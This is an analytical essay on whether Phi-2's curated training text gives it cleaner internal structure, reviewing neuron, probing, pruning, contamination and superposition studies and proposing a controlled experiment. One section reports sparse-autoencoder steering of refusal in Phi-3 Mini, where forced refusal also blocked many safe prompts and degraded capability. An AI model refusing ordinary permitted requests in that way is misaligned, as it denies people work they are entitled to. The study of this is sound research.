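Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have trained for so long, relative to their size, that they have few parameters to spare. Phi-2 saw about 520 tokens per parameter. They also suggest that deeper models may have more layers that can be removed. Neither explanation depends on the quality of the text. They leave open whether distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's output, makes layers harder to remove. That question matters for Phi-2 because larger models wrote much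 of its training text.

Phi-2 differed from most of the other models in one detail. In general, the deeper layers changed the hidden state very little, except for the final layer, which always mattered. In Phi-2, the last few layers all seemed important. Llama 2 7B showed something similar, but only when the researchers considered very large blocks of layers. Experiments on Llama 2 70B suggest that late layers may matter for reasoning. Removing any of them immediately hurt its results on the GSM8K word problems, while its MMLU score held steady until many more were removed. Microsoft chose Phi-2's training text partly to teach reasoning, so its late layers may contribute more to reasoning, but this is a guess because Gromov and colleagues didn't report the reasoning tests for Phi-2.

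### Neurons with a readable effect

The finding that most favours the hypothesis comes from a count of neurons by Lad and colleagues. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, w, to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. The model later multiplies the hidden state by a matrix U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying U by w therefore shows how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's score. For many neurons these effects are small and spread over the whole vocabulary. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a *suppression neuron* strongly lowers them. The researchers identified both kinds by looking for distributions of effects with a few extreme values, mostly positive for prediction neurons and mostly negative for suppression neurons.

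In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. These shares were 5–8 times those in GPT-2 and 3–7 times those in Pythia. A researcher can describe such a neuron fairly easily by listing the tokens it affects most, so in this respect the later Phi models are easier to interpret.

But phi-1, which was also trained on filtered and synthetic text, had fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models. Phi-1 and phi-1.5 have the same architecture and size, so the difference in their counts probably comes from phi-1.5's longer training or broader subject matter. Phi-2's high count may have the same cause.

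The choice of comparison models also favors Phi. GPT-2 and Pythia are older model families, and Lad and colleagues do not give the same multiples for Llama 3.2 or Qwen 2.5. They also say they did not isolate the causes of differences between models.

A readable effect on the output also doesn't make a neuron fully understandable. A neuron that raises the scores of words ending in "-ing" may become active for many reasons. Lad and colleagues tested this kind of neuron in GPT-2 XL by training probes to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used a group of prediction neurons did better than probes that used one, so the information was spread over several neurons, even though each neuron's effect was easy to describe.

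A second group of neurons, called *entropy neurons*, affects how confident a model is but has little influence on which token it ranks highest. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how they do this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Just before a model calculates its token scores, it normalises the hidden state, rescaling the numbers to a standard overall size. A few directions in the hidden state have almost no direct effect on the scores, and entropy neurons write mainly along those directions. This makes the hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks everything in it, including the part that determines the scores.

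Suppose the useful part has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds 4 in an ignored direction at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after normalisation the useful part is 60% as long as it would have been. A gap of 2 between the scores of the two leading tokens shrinks to 1.2. If those were the only candidates, the top token's probability would fall from 88% to 77%, but it would still rank first.

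To measure how much of a neuron's effect takes this route, Stolfo and colleagues fixed its activity at its average value and recorded how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation factor constant, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect:

share through normalisation = 1 − (direct effect / total effect)

If the loss changes by 0.10 in the first test and 0.02 in the second, the share is 80%. For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in Phi-2, GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Google's Gemma 2B. The Phi-2 figure comes from 50 passages of 256 tokens each.

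A high share is a sign of clean structure in the factored sense, because the model can adjust its confidence without changing its choice of token. Phi-2 has a high share, but so does GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model trained on web text, so this kind of structure doesn't require curated data.

Stolfo and colleagues think that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may help create the ignored directions. They compared two 160-million-parameter Pythia models that were identical except that one was trained with dropout and the other without. The model trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of directions with little influence on the token scores. A training setting unrelated to the text can therefore affect the mechanism.

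*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a less tidy property that Phi-2 shares with Llama 2 7B and 13B. In all three models, attention heads concentrate on the few tokens whose hidden states contain extremely large values. The first token in the text is often one of these, even if it is an uninformative word such as "This". *House of Cards* (2024) describes large values at the first token in two Phi-3 models, much like those in Llama 2 13B, though attention to that token was weaker in the Phi-3 models. Gemma 2 differed more from the common pattern than Phi-3 did.

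### Where meaning becomes readable

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, looked for the layers at which Phi-2 detects that a sentence has stopped making sense. The title refers to the N400, a brain response that appears about 400 milliseconds after a person meets an out-of-place word. The researchers built 1,520 sentences from one template. Half ended plausibly, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended with an impossible object, such as "sunlight" instead of "bread".

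Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou recorded Phi-2's hidden states at all 32 layers and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each layer. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random implausible sentence above a random plausible one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reliably beat that in layers 18 to 30, peaking at 0.723 in layer 22. The researchers conclude that Phi-2 detects implausibility only after substantial processing, and cautiously compare this with the delay in human readers.

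Their probe was much weaker than a standard one because they averaged all the numbers from all the tokens in a sentence, leaving one number per layer, and the probe could only set a threshold on that average. If plausible sentences produced the values (1, −1) and implausible ones produced (−1, 1), a standard probe could separate them perfectly, but the average would be 0 for both. The information may therefore have been present in layers 1 to 17 despite the poor results there, and the peak of 0.723 is little evidence of how cleanly Phi-2 represents plausibility.

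The average is also an awkward choice because layer normalisation, as Stolfo and colleagues explain, subtracts the mean of a token's hidden state before the next part of the model receives it. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou rescaled the numbers before averaging them, so their measure may not match the discarded mean exactly, but the probe may still have depended largely on something that Phi-2 doesn't use. They also tried adding the median, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape to the average, but found no reliable improvement.

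The implausible sentences also ended in nouns such as "sunlight" and "gravity", while the plausible ones ended in nouns such as "bread" and "murals", so a probe might partly detect the kind of noun rather than plausibility. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge that overlap in vocabulary between training and test sentences could have affected the results, and they recommend testing on a separate set.

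The researchers also calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the hidden states spread over. In the first six layers, it was higher for the implausible sentences, by at most 1.9 dimensions. The two groups' values converged at layer 12, after which the implausible sentences had slightly lower values. They suggest that the model first spreads conflicting information over more directions and later settles on an interpretation.

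Both results come from Phi-2 alone, so neither helps determine whether the model is unusual. Pythia 2.8B would be a convenient comparison, since it has almost as many parameters as Phi-2 and the same number of layers. If probes trained on Pythia reached a similar peak accuracy at a similar depth, there would be little reason to attribute Phi-2's results to its training text.

Lad and colleagues ran a related test on several model families. They trained probes to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. In the Phi models, as in the others, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined.

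Later evidence from Phi-4 also points to a pattern shared across models. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained probes on ten models, including Phi-4, to predict 58 properties of words, including how common a word is and how pleasant people find it. Properties related to frequency were most readable in earlier layers, and emotional and sensory properties in later ones. When the researchers ordered the properties by depth in each model, the orderings correlated above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same architectural type. They name Qwen3-32B, not Phi-4, as a model in which this information is concentrated around the middle layers.

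In the same experiments, the choice of recording method affected the results about as much as the choice of model, so a difference in method could easily be mistaken for a difference between models. Probes worked better when Tikhomirova and Wulff recorded each word's hidden state in a sentence than when they presented the word alone. The median gain was 0.112 on their main score, which is a probe's performance on the real data minus its performance on shuffled data.

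### Steering a Phi model

If a property has its own direction in the hidden states, a researcher should be able to strengthen that property without affecting unrelated abilities. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a successor to Phi-2 that had received extensive safety training. Their experiment tests for clean structure more directly than any of the measurements on Phi-2.

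Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 features on the hidden states after the sixth layer, with 32 features active at a time. To find the features behind refusal, they asked the model for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail and noted which features were active while it declined. This left fewer than 100 candidates. The researchers then set candidate features to a fixed high value and checked whether the model refused more unsafe requests. They chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect, and later ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B.

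| Model and setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, item held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini, item held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, item held at 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 64.6% |

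The refusal figures come from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised requests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests, but it also damaged the model's knowledge and reasoning. At the higher setting, its score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 82.5% to 35.6%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was answering incorrectly rather than declining to answer. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the other options. The researchers took the widespread damage to "suggest a lack of modularity" in the features they had found.

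Llama showed the same kind of trade-off. At the lower setting, Phi-3 Mini's refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by 32 percentage points and its MMLU score fell by 10 points, while Llama's refusal rate rose by 20 and its MMLU score fell by 9. These results slightly favour Phi-3 Mini, but its refusal rate on safe prompts rose by 35 points, compared with 9 for Llama. Each result depends on one feature from one SAE, and choosing a different feature could reverse the ranking.

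The damage may also have causes other than overlapping features. O'Brien and colleagues held the item at a high value throughout, which could push hidden states outside the range that later layers received in training. That might disrupt a model even if its features had perfectly separate directions. When the researchers instead used a written instruction to consider safety, Phi-3 Mini refused 69.5% of unsafe prompts and scored 68.0% on MMLU. It could therefore become somewhat more cautious with almost no loss on that test, although it also refused more safe prompts.

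Refusal is an imperfect test of pretraining data because developers teach models to refuse mainly through later safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also steered Phi-3 Mini with an item related to Western philosophy, which models ordinarily learn about in pretraining. The model brought up philosophy in answers to unrelated questions. In one answer it credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its test scores also fell, in some cases further than with the refusal item.

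## Why comparing Phi-2 with other models cannot isolate the data

Phi-2 differs from Pythia, Llama 2 and GPT-2 in much more than its training text. Microsoft also chose its size, tokenizer, training length and training settings. Several of these choices can change a model's internal structure even if the text stays the same. Any of those could explain why Phi-2 looks cleaner than another model, or hide a real benefit of the text if it doesn't.

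### Size, depth and tokenizer

Phi-2's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, according to Microsoft's configuration file. Wider hidden states have more room for separate directions, whatever text the model learned from. Suppose two models each store 10,000 features in random directions. A feature's entanglement, its largest overlap with any other feature, would average about 0.08 with 2,560 dimensions and about 0.06 with 4,096. The wider model would look cleaner even though both sets of directions are random. Width therefore puts Phi-2 at a disadvantage when it is compared with wider models and at an advantage over narrower ones.

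A model's depth affects the results of experiments that remove layers. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion in 24. Deleting one layer therefore removes about 2% of the layers in GPT-2 XL and 4% in phi-1.5, so GPT-2 XL may seem more robust simply because each of its layers performs a smaller share of the computation.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between model families. Phi-1.5 uses one from CodeGen-Mono, an earlier model for writing code. If one tokenizer keeps "photosynthesis" whole and another splits it into three pieces, a model using the second has to combine the pieces before it can represent the concept, so a probe may find the concept in a later layer. A model whose tokenizer splits the test words into more pieces will therefore tend to look as if it forms concepts later and less cleanly.

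Differences between tokenizers also distort comparisons of loss per token. If one model reads "photosynthesis" as one token and another reads it as three, they can assign the word the same probability, with a total loss of 4.2, yet the first has a loss of 4.2 per token and the second 1.4. Dividing by the word's 14 letters gives 0.3 for both, which is the fairer comparison.

### Length of training and repeated text

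Phi-2's corpus contains 250 billion tokens, according to Microsoft Research's description of the released model. Phi-2 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the average passage appeared between five and six times. Long training may give a model better-formed features whatever the text, which would make Phi-2 look cleaner than a model that trained for less time, but repeating passages could make the features worse.

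Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each, most of them unique, and repeated a small part of the text many times. In one case, text equal to 0.1% of the training tokens appeared 100 times and made up a tenth of the training. This repetition made a model with 800 million parameters perform little better than one with 340 million.

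They also examined induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, an induction head looks back to the token that followed "Harry" last time and makes "Potter" more likely. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, overall loss rose by at most as much as it would if the model were 15% smaller. But on a test of copying a paragraph, some of the models did only as well as models a third of their size. Repetition also damaged the heads' ability to find the matching earlier token more than it worsened overall loss. Repetition can therefore damage a well-understood mechanism while the model's general performance looks almost normal.

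Microsoft instead repeated Phi-2's whole corpus a few times. In the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, a few repeats did little harm, so the effect on Phi-2 may be small. But the average number of repeats can hide large differences between sources. In phi-1.5, the new synthetic text made up 80% of training, which works out at six passes, while phi-1's older data got just over four. If Microsoft repeated some of Phi-2's textbooks far more often than its web pages, the repetition could have weakened the model's induction heads. A researcher who compared Phi-2 with a web-trained model might then wrongly blame the textbook style.

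### Dropout and weight decay

Phi-2's configuration file sets a dropout rate of 0.1 for what the attention heads and MLPs add to the hidden state. Microsoft probably used this rate in pretraining, but the file alone doesn't prove this, because the same setting can also apply to later fine-tuning.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT models with different amounts of dropout, then tried to change facts stored in them. MEND, an editing method that adjusts the model's parameters, succeeded slightly more often in models trained without dropout. ReFT, which changes the hidden states instead, worked equally well with or without dropout. Liu and colleagues suspect that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so that changing one copy leaves the others in place. If so, dropout could make Phi-2's knowledge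 look more scattered than that of a model trained without it, hiding a benefit of its curated training text.

On another measure, dropout could make Phi-2 look cleaner, because it may strengthen the confidence mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues found in entropy neurons. GPT-2, which OpenAI also trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, has this mechanism too. But so does Llama 2 7B, and Meta reported no dropout for the original LLaMA, so dropout is probably not the only cause.

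Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so only parameters the model keeps using stay large. Li and colleagues trained phi-1.5 with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks parameters by 0.002% per step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on the same text with different amounts of weight decay. Larger values made properties of the text easier for linear probes to read.

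Weight decay also changes the attention heads. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports that, in models with 125 million parameters, stronger weight decay sharply reduced the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. A lower-rank matrix uses fewer directions in the hidden state, so a researcher has fewer to examine. Stronger weight decay can therefore make a model look cleaner on two measures without any change to its data. Microsoft's announcement and model description do not state Phi-2's weight decay, so nobody can correct a comparison for it.

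### How the layers are wired

In some transformers, the MLP in each layer receives the hidden state after the attention heads have added to it. In others, the heads and the MLP work in parallel from the same input. If h is the hidden state entering the layer, a is the heads' output and "norm" is the rescaling step, the hidden state leaving the layer is:

sequential: h + a + MLP(norm(h + a))

parallel: h + a + MLP(norm(h))

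Each layer of Phi-2 runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, although Lad and colleagues describe Phi's layers as sequential. In Microsoft's .NET version of the model, *Phi2DecoderLayer.cs* gives the heads and the MLP the same normalised hidden state and adds both outputs at the end. The original model must also be parallel, because Phi-2's published parameters would not work properly if the layers were wired differently.

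This difference can change the layer at which information appears. Suppose an attention head in layer 10 copies information about "Marie" to the position of "her". In a sequential model, the MLP in layer 10 can use that information, but in a parallel model no MLP can use it until layer 11. Phi-2 could therefore seem to process meaning later than Llama 2, which is sequential, for reasons unrelated to its training text.

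The correction also means that wiring can't explain why Phi-2 has more prediction and suppression neurons than Pythia, since both models have parallel layers. Wiring could still contribute to the gap between Phi-2 and GPT-2, whose layers are sequential.

### What Microsoft has not disclosed about the data

Microsoft Research says Phi-2's corpus contains synthetic text from GPT-3.5 and pages, assessed with GPT-4's help, from two public web collections, Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama. It doesn't give the proportions of these sources or provide the synthetic text. Microsoft (2025) later published a formal data summary, but it describes the contents in one sentence and gives the size only as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

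Without knowing the proportions of each kind of data in the training set, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between models comes from the quality of the data or the amount. Suppose Phi-2 has a clearer direction for Python code than Pythia. The cause may be that its training data contained better-written Python, or just more of it. Microsoft Research says that most of Phi-2's code data is Python and uses a few common packages, so the amount is a plausible explanation. A researcher who knew only that the data was described as "textbook-quality" would be inclined to credit the quality.

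Microsoft Research also doesn't explain how it embedded phi-1.5's knowledge in Phi-2. If it copied phi-1.5's parameters, some of Phi-2's structure may come from phi-1.5's training, which used a different mixture of text. In that case, even an outsider with Phi-2's full corpus could not reproduce Phi-2 by training a new model on it from random starting values.

### Capability and chance

A more capable model may be easier to probe. A model can have a clear direction for implausible sentences only if it can recognize them, for example by knowing that bakers don't bake sunlight. If a probe for plausibility worked better on Phi-2 than on Pythia 2.8B, the curated data might have made Phi-2's representations cleaner, or Phi-2 might understand more of the sentences, as a web-trained model would after enough training.

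Phi-2 may be more capable because of its better text, so capability is not wholly separate from the data. But if clean structure comes only through capability, a developer could get the same benefit by training a larger model on web text. Two equally capable models trained on different text would differ internally only if the text has an effect of its own.

Each of these models also usually comes from a single training run. If Microsoft trained Phi-2 again on the same text with a different random seed, the new model would have somewhat different internals. Nobody outside the company knows how different, so a small gap between Phi-2 and Pythia could be due to chance and could point either way. The editing experiment by Liu and colleagues is more convincing in this respect because they repeated it with five seeds. Results that rely on sparse autoencoders also vary with the autoencoder's own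 seed.

### The choice of test text

Lad and colleagues ran most of their measurements on a million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, so the measurements used the kind of text most familiar to it, and perhaps some passages from its training data. Phi-2 was trained mainly on textbooks and selected web pages. Pythia may therefore look more confident and better organised than it would on unfamiliar text, which would hide an advantage for Phi-2.

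The choice of test sentences could decide which model seems to represent a concept, such as a complaint, more cleanly. Microsoft Research warns that Phi-2 may misinterpret slang and informal English, so it might handle "The update caused my computer to fail" better than "lol the update bricked my rig". Pythia, which was trained on more forum posts, might do about equally well on both. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou's sentences about bakers and bread resemble textbook exercises, so they would probably favour Phi-2 in a comparison with a web-trained model.

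Measurements that use only a model's parameters, such as Lad and colleagues' count of prediction and suppression neurons, avoid this problem. The test text therefore can't explain the high count in the later Phi models, though the other explanations remain possible.

### Inflated test scores

Phi's test scores are a sign of efficiently stored knowledge only if they measure general ability. They can overstate that ability if test questions have leaked into the training text (contamination) or if the developers have tailored the training to the test in some other way.

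In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues checked this for GSM8K, the set of word problems on which Microsoft had reported strong results for phi-1.5 and Phi-2. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the same style, without help from language models. The problems were new, so no existing model could have trained on them.

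Harder problems could explain a lower score on GSM1k, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-2 and another model that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

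Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K than on the new problems in GSM1k. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, so it had learned to solve problems of this kind. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

To find out whether contamination caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, averaged per character so that different tokenizers would not affect the result. A model should assign higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the test higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The developers of Llemma, a family of mathematical models, found a few GSM8K problems in the training data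 they published, yet Llemma's scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the test text an especially high probability.

Zhang and colleagues therefore think that contamination explains only part of the drops. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training problems that resemble the test, or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on it. Training problems that resemble the test are a particular concern with Phi because phi-1 was trained on HumanEval-style exercises. Zhang and colleagues did not establish which of these causes applied to Phi-2.

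An inflated score is weaker evidence about a model's internal structure because the extra points may come from familiarity with one test. Efficient storage of knowledge is then less likely to explain the whole score. The drop for Phi-2 is modest, so this objection reduces its apparent advantage but does not remove it.

Contamination also makes capability harder to control for. Suppose a researcher compares Phi-2 with a web-trained model that has the same GSM8K score. If only Phi-2's score is inflated, the other model is more capable, and its internal structure may look cleaner for that reason. Probing on the GSM8K problems themselves is riskier still, because a hidden state may contain a remembered answer. A probe could read that answer easily, and the researcher could mistake this for an orderly representation of arithmetic.

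### The three versions of phi-1.5

Microsoft has already trained models that allow a nearly matched comparison. Li and colleagues made phi-1.5-web and phi-1.5-web-only alongside phi-1.5 to test how useful web data was compared with synthetic text. All three models have 1.3 billion parameters and the same architecture.

| | phi-1.5-web-only | phi-1.5-web | phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text and code | 100% | about 40% | none |
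| phi-1's data | none | about 20% | 20% |
| New synthetic text | none | about 40% | 80% |
| Tokens seen in training | no figure published | 300 billion | 150 billion |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 47.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.9% | 37.9% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | under 3% | 44.6% | 40.2% |
| HumanEval (Python) | 17.2% | 41.4% | 34.1% |

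The benefit of synthetic text depended on the test. Phi-1.5 scored far higher than phi-1.5-web-only on word problems, but the two were level on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say may rely more on memorised knowledge. Phi-1.5-web, which mixed web text back in, scored higher than phi-1.5 on word problems and coding, but it also trained on twice as many tokens, so its lead may be partly due to the longer training.

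Even phi-1.5-web-only was trained on curated data, because Li and colleagues filtered its web text with the method they had used for phi-1. Comparing it with phi-1.5 would test synthetic text against filtered web text. The closest model trained without this filter is Falcon-RW-1.3B, which used the full RefinedWeb collection, while phi-1.5-web-only used about 15% of it. Phi-1.5-web-only scored about 5 points higher on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. But another organisation built the Falcon model, and phi-1.5-web-only was also trained on code, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

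Comparing the hidden states of the three phi-1.5 models would give much better evidence than any comparison between Phi-2 and Llama 2, but Microsoft released only phi-1.5. A user named sanqiang asked for phi-1.5-web on Hugging Face, in *Any plan to release phi-1.5 web mentioned in your paper?*, and a reply relayed that the team had no plans to release it. Li and colleagues say they left web-crawl data out of the released model to avoid exposing it to harmful content. Phi-1.5-web-only does not appear to be public either, and there is no known published comparison of the three models' internals.

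### A fair test

A fair test would require training new models that differ only in the text they learn from. They would share the same architecture, tokenizer, optimiser settings, number of training tokens and number of passes through the corpus. Researchers would train several models on each corpus, perhaps five, with different random seeds, to check whether models trained on different text differ more than models trained on the same text.

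Public data is good enough for a first experiment. FineWeb is a large collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational, so the two differ by a filter much like the one used for phi-1. The researcher would take samples of the same size from each. Otherwise the smaller, filtered corpus would need more passes to provide the same amount of training, and the test would mix the effects of filtering and repetition.

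An educational filter also changes the topics, since it is likely to keep more biology lessons and fewer football reports. A third corpus could have the same topics as the filtered sample but lower-scoring pages. For other corpora, researchers could copy one fixed set of pages and add a single fault to each copy, such as duplicates or garbled text, or have a language model rewrite the pages with the same facts. They could then attribute a change in structure to a particular property of the text.

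Weight decay, an optimiser setting, needs to be chosen carefully because its best value depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues found that models of several sizes trained on 20 tokens per parameter reached their lowest loss with a weight decay of 0.5 or more. A model trained on 140 tokens per parameter did best with 0.1. The best value could also differ between corpora, so using the same value for all of them could favour one. Running the main comparison at two values of weight decay would show whether the result depends on it.

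The researcher should compare the models twice, once after the same number of training tokens and once at the same loss. The first comparison measures the total effect of the text, including any effect it has by making the model more capable. For the second, the researcher would take the model with the lower final loss and use a version saved when its loss equalled the other model's final loss. If the model trained on educational text is cleaner after equal tokens but not at equal loss, the filter probably helps by making the model more capable. If it is cleaner in both comparisons, the text probably also has an effect apart from capability. The second comparison is imperfect because the earlier version has had less training.

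The loss depends on the test text, since each model will do better on text like its training data. The researcher should therefore measure both loss and structure on unseen passages from both corpora, and report the results for each corpus separately. If the educational model looks cleaner only on educational passages, the advantage may come only from familiarity with that kind of text. Because the corpora are public, the researcher could also search them for the test sentences and remove any matches before training.

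No single measure of structure is reliable enough to settle the question. A reasonable set would include probe accuracy, how entangled the probes' directions are, the number of active SAE items needed for a given accuracy, and a test of whether changing one property leaves others unchanged. Researchers should choose the measures in advance, because with enough of them each corpus will score better on some by chance. Copies of the models with random parameters would provide a baseline. If the random copies show the same difference between two kinds of passages as the trained models do, the difference comes from the passages.

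Researchers have already published much of what such a test requires. Han and colleagues trained models with Llama 2's architecture, at up to 4 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, and models with the OLMo 2 architecture on OLMo-Mix-1124, another open corpus. Comparing these two groups can't isolate the effect of the data because they differ in both architecture and corpus. Liu and colleagues released their code and their versions of Pythia, trained on the Pile. A researcher could train the same Pythia architecture on FineWeb-Edu with the same settings and compare the resulting models with theirs.

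A well-funded academic group could afford to train five models the size of Phi-1.5 on each of two corpora. Phi-1.5 took about 1,500 A100-hours, or hours of computing on a single A100, a common data-centre chip. Ten such models would take about 15,000, less than half of the roughly 32,000 that Microsoft used to train Phi-2 once.

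## Why less noise might leave more room for clear features

Until someone runs such a test, the main argument for expecting cleaner structure from curated text is that a language model has limited room for features. It has fewer dimensions than there are features worth representing, so it has to store them in overlapping directions. Overlapping features interfere with each other, which makes them harder to read and to change separately. Noisy text makes the crowding worse by adding features of its own or using up capacity the model needs for something else. Without that text, the remaining features should have more room and overlap less.

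Models have fewer dimensions than features to represent, and noise can stop them from learning useful facts. But these facts only weakly support the claim that removing noise reduces overlap between features. A model may use the freed space for other features, and how features vary in the text seems to affect overlap more than the number of features does.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

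*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and may represent millions of abstract concepts. But their hidden states have only a few thousand dimensions (2,560 in Phi-2). If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, Phi-2 could represent only 2,560 features at any one layer.

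Elhage and colleagues explained in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, how a network can get around this limit. Their model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list and then tries to restore the original:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error for each feature, weighted by that feature's importance I:

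loss = I₁(x₁ − x̂₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

In a language model, a feature's importance is roughly how much it helps predict the next token. Sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero, also matters. Elhage and colleagues gave the toy model five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it spaced all five evenly around a circle.

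Sparsity makes this possible because two features can interfere with each other only when both are active. If two unrelated features are each active 10% of the time, they coincide 1% of the time, so the model can represent an extra feature with only occasional errors. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) restates a limit that Elhage and colleagues took from the mathematics of compressed signals. To recover n features, each active with probability p, a layer needs at least about n · p · ln(1/p) dimensions, multiplied by an unknown constant. If that constant is 1, a layer can hold about 4 features per dimension when each is active 10% of the time, and about 22 when each is active 1% of the time.

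Curating text changes both quantities. In a corpus of textbooks, definitions are common and casino advertisements are rare. Overlap between two common features causes frequent errors, so the theory predicts that a model will give common, important features directions that overlap less. This prediction favours the hypothesis, at least for the subjects a corpus covers well.

The same theory suggests that a model will fill any room it gains with other features. In the example with 80% sparsity, the model stored four features and ignored a fifth. If a developer removed one of the four from the data, the model could store the fifth in its place, with as much overlap as before. A language model has a great many rare facts and fine distinctions left to learn. Removing spam might therefore let it learn more chemistry instead of reducing the overlap among the features it already represents.

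Katta also doubts that the data alone determines how tightly a model packs its features. Models with the same number of parameters perform about equally well across a wide range of shapes. A model with twice the width and a quarter of the layers of another has half as many neurons, so it must pack twice as many features per neuron to learn the same ones. Tighter packing requires sparser features, but both models trained on the same text. Katta concludes that either the two models learn different features or superposition is an incomplete theory. The conflict disappears if neither model is close to the limit on how tightly it can pack features, which is possible, but the argument shows that a corpus doesn't come with a fixed number of features that every model will learn.

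### How much overlap is unavoidable

A formula called the Welch bound gives the least overlap that is possible for a given number of features. If a model stores N features in M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement of any feature is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

With 12 features in four dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. With eight features it is √(4/28), or about 0.38. Removing a third of the features therefore lowers the minimum by 0.05. The benefit nearly vanishes in a model as wide as Phi-2:

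| Features (N) | Dimensions (M) | Lowest possible value of the highest entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,560 | 0.0197 |
| 100,000 | 2,560 | 0.0195 |
| 10,000 | 2,560 | 0.0170 |

When there are many more features than dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√M, which depends only on the model's width. A filter that removed 900,000 of a million features would barely change it.

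Trained models can also have far more overlap than the bound requires. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group that built phi-1.5) measured this overlap in a transformer with four layers and four dimensions. They generated its training data with three simple processes, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. Each process produced four distinct sequences, and they treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. They made one process rarer than the others, varied how much data it contributed, and trained the model ten times on each mixture with different random seeds.

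The sequences from the rare process were the most entangled. As their share of the data rose, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the others. But that average was around 0.8, nearly twice the minimum of 0.43. The model used its four dimensions so inefficiently that it could have greatly reduced the overlap without losing any features. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how much they overlap.

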